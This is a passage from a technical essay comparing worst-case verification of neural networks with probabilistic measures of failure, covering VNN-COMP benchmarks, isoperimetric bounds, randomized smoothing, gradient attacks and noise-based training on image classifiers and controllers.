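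The problem is worse for a network that controls a vehicle, because its outputs affect the inputs it receives next. Retraining the network or moving it to another vehicle therefore changes the input distribution, and the engineers have to measure the fraction of violating inputs again. Retraining also invalidates a proof that no violation exists, but moving an unchanged network does not, provided that its inputs stay in the region the proof covers.

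Cardelli and colleagues' own measure is also a probability, but not one over inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it amounts to a collection of possible networks. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define its safety as

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{P}_{w}\big(f^{w}(x) \text{ is safe for every } x \text{ in the region}\big)$$

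where $f^w$ is the network with weights $w$. The order of "probability" and "for every" matters. Imagine a thousand equally likely networks, each of which fails on its own small patch of the region, with no overlap between the patches. For any given input, at least 999 of the networks are right, but $P_{\text{safe}}$ is zero because every network has a violation somewhere.

Cardelli and colleagues estimate a probability of this kind by drawing networks at random and running a verifier on each. The standard Chernoff bound requires 738 networks for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, but they use a tighter bound that often needs fewer. Wicker and colleagues object that this method gives only statistical confidence, and they compute a certified lower bound instead. Both groups treat inputs in the worst case, but they disagree about whether sampling the networks is good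 enough.

### What a proof covers

A complete verifier that returns UNSAT has proved that no input $x$ satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(f(x))$. This guarantee does not cover anything the engineers left out of $P$, $Q$ or $f$.

The region $P$ is often a perturbation ball around one test image. Running a verifier on 10,000 such balls proves at most 10,000 separate theorems, and a new photograph will normally lie outside all of the balls. Researchers summarise these results as certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier has proved that the ball contains no violation. Each proof covers the worst case within its ball, but the percentage is a statistic across balls, so anyone who expects the same percentage on new images is assuming that they come from the same distribution as the test set.

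The ball may also be the wrong region to check. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) questions whether real attackers limit themselves to tiny perturbations. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write an entirely new message. A proof about small changes to pixels covers none of these attacks, but the same objection applies to a violation probability measured inside the same ball.

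The postcondition $Q$ covers only the failure that somebody wrote down. Many ACAS Xu networks satisfy property φ3 but violate φ2, so an engineer who had specified only φ3 would have approved them. Some properties are also hard to state in the available tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the competition's older specification language could not express properties involving several applications of a network. One such property is that raising one input must never lower the output, because checking it means comparing two runs. A new version, released in 2026, removes this limit, but it does not help with a property like "never cause a catastrophe", for which nobody has a formula. Christiano thinks the difficulty of specification looks, at first sight, more like an unfixable problem than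 the difficulty of the computation does.

The function $f$ in the proof can also differ slightly from the program that runs. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, while computers round at almost every step. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss the specified limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another "refuted" it with a counterexample that relied on the tolerance, and the judges could in principle count both as correct.

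In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly in the region and recomputed the output in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool still received full points, but the counterexample did not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but still dependent on the software. A proof avoids this dependence if it leaves a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

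Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to produce an input that shows it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, which discourages careless claims. Even so, one entrant, SobolBox, sometimes returned UNSAT, meaning that no violation exists, based on sampling and optimisation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Vibecheck, which came second, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

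For uses that tolerate only one failure in a billion hours, the chance that the proof is wrong may well be a bigger concern than the failure rate it was meant to address. This weakens the claim that a proof gives a certainty no measurement can match, although a proof from a well-tested verifier may still be the best evidence available.

### What verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks for the year before. The table shows a selection from 2026. "Free inputs" are the numbers that can vary within the region, and the last column is the average time limit per instance.

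| Benchmark | Parameters | Free inputs | Instances | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 275 | 6 | 80 | about 0.5 min |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | about 0.3 min |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | about 2 min |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | about 1.7 min |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | about 1.7 min |
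| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | about 17 min |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 min |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool that runs out of time on an instance gets no points for it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest image generator has 68 million parameters but only five free inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes, which is infeasible with 150,000 inputs. The largest network in the competition is still VGGNet16, whose benchmark dates from 2022, although tools have improved in the four years since.

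The sentence classifier in the language example has about 4,000 parameters and 30 free inputs, while large language models have billions of parameters and read long texts. No benchmark in the competition uses a network close to that size.

Developers can make verification easier by training a network with the proof in mind. CORA, another entrant, can train robust networks as well as verify them. Christiano also thinks that verification may be feasible for an "easy" property that a network satisfies by a wide margin. If a network never comes near the forbidden outputs, a verifier can use crude bounds and still succeed.

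For image classifiers, the true worst-case accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which may be too low because a verifier can fail to find a proof that exists, and accuracy under attack, which may be too high because an attack can miss violations. The gap consists of the images for which the attack found no violation and the verifier found no proof.

Accuracy under attack therefore limits what any verifier could certify. Wang and colleagues' attack-trained network withstood their attack on 40.1% of new CIFAR-10 images, so a perfect verifier could have certified at most 40.1% of those images for the same perturbations. The network was also somewhat less accurate on images with random noise than the network trained on noise. A buyer who insisted on certified behaviour would give up some everyday accuracy for a guarantee that covered fewer than half of the images.

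### When nearly every network fails

Supporters of the probabilistic view reply that a standard nearly every network fails is not much use for choosing between networks. Given unlimited time, a complete verifier would find violations near at least 98% of the test images for either Robey and colleagues' ordinary network or Wang and colleagues' noise-trained one. An engineer concerned only with sensor noise could not tell from these results which network makes fewer errors. For much larger networks, the verifier would probably time out without a result.

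Ladner and colleagues describe a method in NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, that uses conformal prediction. This statistical technique uses a sample of results to compute a range likely to contain new ones. The method works better on larger networks and inputs, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

The reply is weaker when the worst-case result is more than a yes or no. An engineer can compare networks by the largest perturbation for which each has a proof, or by the share of test images with certified balls. A probability does not always show which network is safer either. Marzari and colleagues' intervals for the 34 ACAS Xu networks that failed φ2 were too wide to show that any one was safer than another.

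An engineer can also meet the worst-case standard with a network that fails it on its own. Marzari and colleagues' exact counter lists boxes of inputs that it has proved wholly safe. A system could use the network only in those boxes and pass all other inputs to a simpler backup controller. The list doesn't have to be complete, because the backup can handle any boxes the counter left undecided. The engineer can then predict how often the backup will run from the probability, under the operational profile, that an input falls outside the safe boxes. The backup has to be safe because an attacker could trigger it on purpose, but the attacker could not use those inputs to make the network violate the property.

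## The case that the two measures are linked

A third group of researchers thinks that a violation probability and a worst-case guarantee limit each other. If a network fails on some share of random inputs, geometry limits how far a typical input can be from a failure. If a network's output changes slowly enough, every violation is surrounded by other violations, so a small enough violation fraction rules out all but the slightest violations. Both arguments rest on theorems, but how much they imply in practice depends on the distribution and the number of inputs.

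### From a probability to a distance

Take an image $x_0$ with $n$ pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Assume that the noise does not change the correct label. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the network mislabels, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x_0$ lands in $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then gives, for any distance $t \ge 0$,

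$$\mathbb{P}\big(d(x, E) \le t\big) \ \ge\ \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $x$ is a noisy copy, $d(x,E)$ is the straight-line distance from $x$ to the nearest error, and Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. When μ is below one half, the right-hand side reaches one half at $t = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ of an error.

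The inequality holds for an error set of any shape. Of all the sets that the noise hits with probability μ, the one farthest from the noisy copies is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The name "isoperimetric" comes from an older problem of enclosing a given area with the shortest possible fence, where the best shape is a disc.

The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For σ = 0.1 and the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has length about 5.5, and errors are much closer than that:

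| Probability of an error in noise (μ) | Half of noisy copies lie within | 99% of noisy copies lie within |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| $10^{-15}$ | 0.79 | 1.03 |

Making errors a million times rarer, from 1% to $10^{-8}$, raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.56. For half of the noisy copies to be as far from an error as they are from the original image, μ would have to be below about $10^{-669}$.

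The inequality applies to noisy copies of an image, not to the original image $x_0$ at their centre. Suppose a network mislabels only the inputs more than 5.71 away from $x_0$. With the same noise, about 1% of noisy copies are that far away, and half of all noisy copies are within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires. But $x_0$ itself is 5.71 away from the nearest error, so an attacker who starts there has to change it a lot. If a camera adds this much noise to every picture, the system receives the noisy copies, so the distance between the original image and the nearest error gives little protection.

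### Do real networks follow the formula?

If the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat, the original image is exactly $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ from the nearest error. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave roughly as if their boundaries were flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. If the boundary were flat, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise level. They compared this predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-guided attack found.

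The comparison covered networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Some networks were trained normally and some on noisy images. One CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially, with violations found by an attack used as training examples. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than they would be if the boundary were flat. An attack may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could all be somewhat shorter than those measured.

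The formula can be far off for individual images. The ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08, from which the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary at 0.024 were flat, the network would mislabel about 38% of the noisy copies, so unless its error rate was that high, the boundary is curved there.

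Ford and colleagues then tested the isoperimetric inequality. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran a 200-step attack from every copy, and took the median distance to an error. On all five networks, this median was close to the largest value the inequality allows given the network's error rate in noise. They conclude that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increases robustness to small perturbations primarily by lowering the error rate in noise.

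This conclusion is hard to avoid for noisy images, because a network near the limit can push errors much farther away only by making fewer of them. The evidence for undisturbed images is weaker, because the theorem does not cover them. Training on noise increased the CIFAR-10 network's tolerance of noise more than adversarial training did, but adversarial training moved the nearest error farther away. If making fewer errors in noise fully explained the distance to the nearest error, the same method should have done better on both measures.

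An adversarially trained classifier for MNIST digits does not fit this pattern at all. It resisted small perturbations, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes. Large noise pushes many pixels past the rounding threshold, so rounding no longer cancels it.

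The link also gives developers a quick way to check a claimed defence. They can measure whether it improves accuracy in Gaussian noise, which doesn't require gradients. Several published defences for ImageNet hid the gradients that attacks follow, so attacks failed even though the errors were still there. Other researchers later broke these defences, and Ford and colleagues found that none of the ones they tested improved accuracy in noise. This check would wrongly reject the MNIST classifier, though, since that network did resist small perturbations.

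Few networks come close to zero errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise (σ = 0.1), and for about 40% of test images it still mislabelled at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. For each of these images, the inequality implies that half of the noisy copies are within 0.31 of an error.

### Twenty million samples without an error

Gaussian noise around one image is an artificial distribution. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, proved a similar link for the distribution that their networks were trained and tested on. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The network has to tell which sphere the point is on. If the network mislabels a share μ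 of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The proof relies on the fact that the error set farthest from a typical point is a cap around one pole. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a small cap must extend almost to it. In 500 dimensions, a cap holding 1% of the surface begins only about 0.10 above the plane of the equator.

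The experiment used 500 dimensions and a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. Next, they ran an attack that moved a point along its own sphere, so that the correct label stayed the same. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The average distance of 0.18 is consistent with the theorem's approximate limit of 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

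A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and still so close. After a suitable rotation of the input, this network computes

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2 + \alpha_2 z_2^2 + \dots + \alpha_{500} z_{500}^2$$

and assigns the point to the inner sphere if the result is below 1. On the inner sphere, the squares add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the 500 coefficients. A random point gives every coefficient a small weight, and coefficients that are too high cancel others that are too low. An attacker can move the point towards a single axis until one bad coefficient has most of the weight. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million examples, 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside this range, but they estimated its error rate at about $10^{-20}$. When they trained the same design on a fresh supply of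 points, all 500 coefficients were within the range and the network had no errors at all.

The number of dimensions matters. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack on the two-layer network found no errors, although some may have existed.

### Other distributions

Gilmer and colleagues also found that the same theorem could not hold for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error set that contains about 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so an error set at the far end of one of those few directions can be far from most digits. For such data, the test error alone does not force errors to be close, so a network could become more robust without making fewer test errors.

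For a violation fraction, the relevant distribution is the uniform one. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove an inequality for a box with sides of length 1. If violations fill a share μ of the box, with μ below one half, at least half of the box lies within

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

of a violation. This is 0.93 for μ = 1% and 2.24 for μ = $10^{-8}$. Two random points in a 3,072-dimensional box are typically about 22.6 apart, so both distances are short. In a box with five inputs, like the regions for an ACAS Xu network, no two points are more than 2.24 apart, so the second figure adds nothing.

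The inequality is also much weaker when an attacker can change every pixel by a limited amount. Suppose the violations are all the images whose top-left pixel value is above 0.99. They make up 1% of the box, but for half of all images, an attacker has to change that pixel by at least 0.49, which is more than a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows. Shafahi and colleagues point out the same weakness and give reasons to think a better proof cannot remove it.

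A similar result holds on a grid where each of $n$ inputs is either 0 or 1. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, show that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the points, an attacker who changes about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ of the inputs can raise the error rate to 50%. For 10,000 inputs, that is about 117 changes. They add that such results do not yet cover the distributions that produce real images or voices.

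How close errors are depends more on how widely the images spread through the space than on the number of dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but the best possible classifier is no easier to fool, because all the distances double as well. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged digits with about the same number of pixels.

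### Adversarial examples without test error

In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) objects to deriving adversarial examples from test error at all. He builds on work by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal to prove limits on robustness that apply to every classifier, even one that makes no errors on undisturbed inputs.

Suppose that cat and dog pictures are equally common, and that a certain cat picture and dog picture are within the attacker's reach of each other. If the classifier labels the dog picture "dog", the attacker can turn the cat picture into an input labelled "dog". If it labels the dog picture "cat", it is wrong even without an attack. At least one picture in each such pair is therefore vulnerable, so if a share $s$ of the cat pictures can each be paired with a different dog picture in this way, the error rate under attack is at least $s/2$.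 This bound holds even if the classifier makes no errors on ordinary pictures.

This is a valid objection to the claim that test error is the only source of adversarial examples. It does not affect the isoperimetric inequality, which shows only that errors in noise imply errors nearby, not the reverse.

The objection also depends on what counts as an error. If the attacker has turned a cat picture into a real dog picture, "dog" is now the right label. Diochnos and colleagues count an altered input as an error only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered input itself, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under their definition. Dohmatob's result is perhaps best read as a warning about the property, which no network can satisfy if the perturbation balls are large enough to contain true members of another class. For example, one of his explicit limits applies only to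 attacks that can move an input at least the distance between the centres of the two classes.

### Turning reliability in noise into a worst-case radius

So far, the link has been bad news for anyone who relies on a small violation probability. Randomized smoothing uses much the same mathematics to get a worst-case guarantee out of one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base network $f$ and build a new classifier $g$ from it. To label an input $x$, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise to $x$ many times and chooses the label that $f$ gives most often. If $f$ gives label A to the noisy copies with probability at least $p_A$, and $p_A$ is above one half, then $g$ gives label A to every input within

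$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

of $x$. The proof has three steps:

1. An attacker shifts $x$ by some vector δ, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The question is how much of label A's share this could cost.
2. The most fragile $f$ consistent with $p_A$ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, it still gives label A with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$.
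3. This probability stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so label A keeps its majority.

If $1 - p_A$ is the error probability μ, $R$ equals the distance in the isoperimetric inequality. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error by $f$, and $g$ makes no error within 0.23 of the original image $x$. Both statements can be true because $f$ and $g$ are different classifiers. Even if $f$ mislabels $x$ itself, $g$ can be right everywhere within that distance, because a single point has zero probability under the noise.

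Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. If 99,000 get label A at σ = 0.25, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 0.57. A perturbation of that length could change one pixel value by a little over half its range, or about 300 values by 8/255 each. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius is only about 0.95. With ten times as many copies, all agreeing, it would be about 1.09.

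The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $g$ is not constant. It is unusual in combining the two standards, since the guarantee covers every perturbation in the ball, including the attacker's best one, but holds only with statistical confidence. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44% because the larger radius requires more noise.

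An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy $g$, which runs $f$ many times for every prediction. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, the sampled version of $g$ returned no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this happen more often with a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius.

A low error rate on ordinary inputs does not guarantee that smoothing will work. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, give an example with two separate discs of data in a plane. The base classifier labels one disc "minus" and everything else "plus", so it makes no errors on the data. With enough noise, most noisy copies of any point land outside the "minus" disc, so the smoothed classifier labels everything "plus" and has an error rate of 50%. They also show that a variant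 of smoothing that ignores places without data can still turn an error rate that is exponentially small in the number of dimensions into a constant one. A certificate depends on the probability measured in noise around the input, which can be very different from the test error.

### How small a fraction excludes a violation

A violation fraction can also rule out violations directly if we know the Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast the safety margin changes. A violation has margin $m$ if the safety margin there is $-m$. As before, the violations around it fill a cube of half-width $r = m/L$.

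Let the region be a larger cube of half-width $h$. If the small cube lies entirely inside it, violations take up at least

$$\left(\frac{2r}{2h}\right)^n = \left(\frac{r}{h}\right)^n$$

of the region. If the violation is at a corner, only half of the small cube's width fits inside the region in each dimension, and the share falls to $(r/2h)^n$. When $r$ is half of $h$, the shares are:

| Position of the violation | 5 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
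|---|---|---|
| Small cube inside the region | 3.1% | about $10^{-925}$ |
| At a corner | 0.098% | about $10^{-1850}$ |

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a version of this bound for straight-line distance, with a ball in place of the cube. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) applies similar reasoning to perturbations. A perturbation that fools a network at some input by a wide enough margin also fools it at nearby inputs.

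The table can also be used to test for safety. For a network with five input dimensions, a violation fraction below 0.098% proves that the region contains no violation with a margin of $m$ or more. Testing about 3,070 randomly sampled points and finding no violation would establish with 95% confidence that the fraction is below this threshold. With 3,072 input dimensions, the fraction would have to be far smaller than sampling could establish.

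The five-input case looks encouraging mainly because $r$ is so large. If $r$ is a hundredth of $h$, the corner share is about $3 \times 10^{-12}$, and random testing would need about a trillion samples. Engineers also need a proven value of $L$, and Cohen and colleagues note that these tend to be very loose for large networks. Doubling $L$ halves $r$, which divides the required fraction by 32 with five inputs and by about $10^{925}$ with 3,072. In any case, the test can miss violations with a margin smaller than $m$.

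An engineer who does know $L$ has little reason to sample at random. When $r$ is half of $h$ and there are five inputs, 32 cubes of half-width $r$ cover the whole region. If the network has no violation at any of the 32 centres, it is certain, rather than 95% likely, that the region contains no violation with a margin above $m$. With 3,072 inputs, covering the region this way would take about $10^{925}$ cubes.

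## Why search finds violations that random sampling misses

Isoperimetry implies that errors lie close to noisy images, but random sampling may never find one. The attack in *Adversarial Spheres* found errors after 20 million random points had revealed none, because it used the network's derivatives to choose which direction to move.

### How a gradient attack works

Training computes how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. A gradient attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, it works as follows:

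1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss for label $y$.
2. Work backwards through the layers to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every input. One backward pass gives all 3,072 derivatives for a CIFAR-10 image and costs about as much as a few ordinary runs of the network.
3. Raise each input whose derivative is positive and lower each input whose derivative is negative, all by the same small amount α.
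4. Pull any input that has moved too far back to the edge of the perturbation ball, or back into the valid range of pixel values.
5. Stop if the network now gives a wrong label. Otherwise, repeat from the new image.

In symbols, each round computes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y))\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $\nabla_x$ stands for the derivatives with respect to the inputs, and Π is the correction in step 4. A single large step is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the repeated version is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A typical PGD attack on CIFAR-10 takes 20 steps of 2/255 and lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255. Four steps in a constant direction would reach that limit, so most of the steps are there to let the attack change course as the derivatives change.

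### A linear example

The advantage of search is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the only other label, so the classifier errs when $g(x)$ is negative. Suppose $g$ is a weighted sum of $n = 3{,}072$ inputs plus a constant, and the weights all have size $a$ but differ in sign. Each input can change by up to ε.

The most harmful perturbation moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers $g$, reducing $g$ by $na\varepsilon$ in total. Suppose the margin, the value of $g$ at the unperturbed input, is a tenth of that.

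A random perturbation moves each input by an independent amount, uniform between −ε and ε, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon/\sqrt{3}$. Most of these movements cancel in the sum, so the total shift has a standard deviation of only $a\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. Measured in standard deviations, the margin is

$$\frac{0.1\,na\varepsilon}{a\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}} = 0.1\sqrt{3n} = 9.6$$

A random perturbation causes an error only if it lands at least 9.6 standard deviations out on the harmful side, which has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-22}$. A tester trying a billion random perturbations per second would wait about 90,000 years, on average, for the first error. A gradient attack finds an error in one step. The derivative of $g$ with respect to each input has the same sign as that input's weight, so the attack lowers $g$ by moving each input in the opposite direction, and moving every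 input by slightly more than ε/10 crosses the boundary.

The random perturbation is also much longer than the attack perturbation, with a typical length of 32ε compared with about 5.5ε, but almost none of that length points towards the boundary.

The gap depends heavily on the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Margin in standard deviations | Chance that a random perturbation causes an error |
|---|---|---|
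| 5 | 0.39 | 35% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4% |
| 784 | 4.8 | about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 3,072 | 9.6 | about $3 \times 10^{-22}$ |

With five inputs, as in an ACAS Xu network, a few random tests would probably expose the problem. How often random tests cause an error depends on how many inputs influence the score. If one of the 3,072 inputs had all of the weight, a random perturbation would cause an error 45% of the time.

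### Accurate classifiers that only a search can break

The linear example concerns one input near a boundary. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues show that nearly all inputs can lie near one, even when the classifier is almost perfect.

Their model draws each of two classes from a ball of radius 1. The centres of the balls are $2h$ apart, and the classifier's boundary is flat and lies halfway between them. When $h$ is small, the balls overlap a great deal. If the points are spread uniformly over the balls, three limits hold:

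- The classifier mislabels a share of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h^2)^{n/2}$ of the points.
- The best attack of length $r$ fails on a share of at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-(r-h)^2)^{n/2}$.
- A random perturbation of length up to $r$ produces an error with probability at most $\left(1-\left(\tfrac{h}{1+r}\right)^2\right)^{n/2}$.

For 3,072 inputs, $h = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, the classifier is wrong on at most one point in ten million, yet an attack that moves each point by at most $r$ fails on at most one in ten million. A random perturbation with the same maximum length causes an error less than once in 40,000 tries. A change of length 0.2 is small, since two random points of the same class are typically about 1.4 apart.

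These limits are compatible because a typical point in a high-dimensional ball is close to the middle in any one direction, and therefore about $h$ from the boundary. Random perturbations rarely move the point that far toward the boundary, but an attacker can easily do so.

An attacker can also reuse a successful perturbation on new inputs without searching again. In the same example, every perturbation that pushes one point at least 0.2 past the boundary also pushes a second random point of the same class across it, except with a probability of less than one in a million.

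The exception is when each class fills half a ball and the two flat faces touch. Typical points then lie extremely close to the boundary, and random perturbations reveal the weakness in any number of dimensions. Sutton and colleagues' limit implies that at least 12% of random perturbations of length up to 1 cause an error as the number of dimensions grows. A gap between the classes makes this probability shrink towards zero. The gap is normally a good thing because it keeps typical inputs away from the boundary, but it also makes random testing miss the errors.

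Real networks show a similar pattern. The researchers trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each image, they computed the gradient once, tried 256 step sizes in that direction, and recorded the smallest that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations, scaled to various multiples of that step size. The table gives results on test images, and each figure in the first two rows is the median over a selection of class pairs.

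| Data | Images the attack fooled | Of those, fooled by any of 2,000 random perturbations, up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

Random perturbations did worst on ImageNet, which fits the theory, since each ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values, roughly fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

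But the theory does not fit the CIFAR-10 figures closely. If the boundary near an image were flat, a random perturbation up to ten times as long as the distance to the boundary would cross it at most one time in ten million. With 2,000 tries per image, at most about 0.02% of images should have failed, but 40.57% did. One likely reason is that the attack searched in only one direction and so overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were half the recorded one, each random perturbation would cause an error about 0.3% of the time, and at least one of the 2,000 would almost certainly do so. Curved boundaries could also explain part of the gap.

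Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which add random noise to detect attacks or certify robustness need exponentially more samples as the number of input dimensions grows. This is right for a tester trying to find an error by chance with noise of a fixed total length. It does not count against randomized smoothing as Cohen and colleagues use it, because their procedure takes a majority vote and does not need to find a rare error. Their noise also has a fixed size per pixel, so its total length grows with the number of pixels.

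### Training on random noise

If random testing misses the errors that attacks find, training on random perturbations may fail to remove them. Robey and colleagues designed a training method for probabilistic robustness, and their results are a good test of this.

The method draws random perturbations of each training image and concentrates on the most harmful ones. It minimises a quantity called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases. For a tolerance of 1%, this is the average over the worst 1% of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the method compares with adversarial training against PGD as follows:

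| Accuracy | Robey and colleagues' method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed images | 93.82% | 84.38% |
| Random perturbations, on average | 93.77% | 84.15% |
| ProbAcc(0.01) | 88.55% | 82.32% |
| Under a PGD attack | 0.71% | 47.07% |

At least 87.8% of the test images (88.55 minus 0.71) therefore meet the 1% tolerance but still have an error that the attack can find, compared with 77.9% for the ordinarily trained network. Relative to ordinary training, the method raised ProbAcc(0.01) by more than nine percentage points and slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

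The linear example suggests why the method can help much more against noise than against the attack. In that example, the worst 1% of random perturbations shift the score by 2.7 standard deviations on average, while an attacker can shift it by 96. Concentrating on the worst random cases therefore prepares a network for less than 3% of the shift an attacker can produce. Drawing more samples helps little, since even the worst of a million random perturbations would typically produce only about 5% of the attacker's shift.

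For a system that encounters only random noise of this kind, Robey and colleagues' method is the better choice on every relevant row of the table. The method is less attractive on MNIST digits, where each pixel could change by 0.3. Their network scored 98.54% on ProbAcc(0.01), 0.2 percentage points higher than the adversarially trained network, but under attack it scored 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for the adversarially trained network.

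### Does adversarial training give noise robustness for free?

PRBench (November 2025) covers 13 training methods, seven datasets and ten network designs. In it, Zhang and colleagues found that training against attacks usually helps against noise too, but not vice versa.

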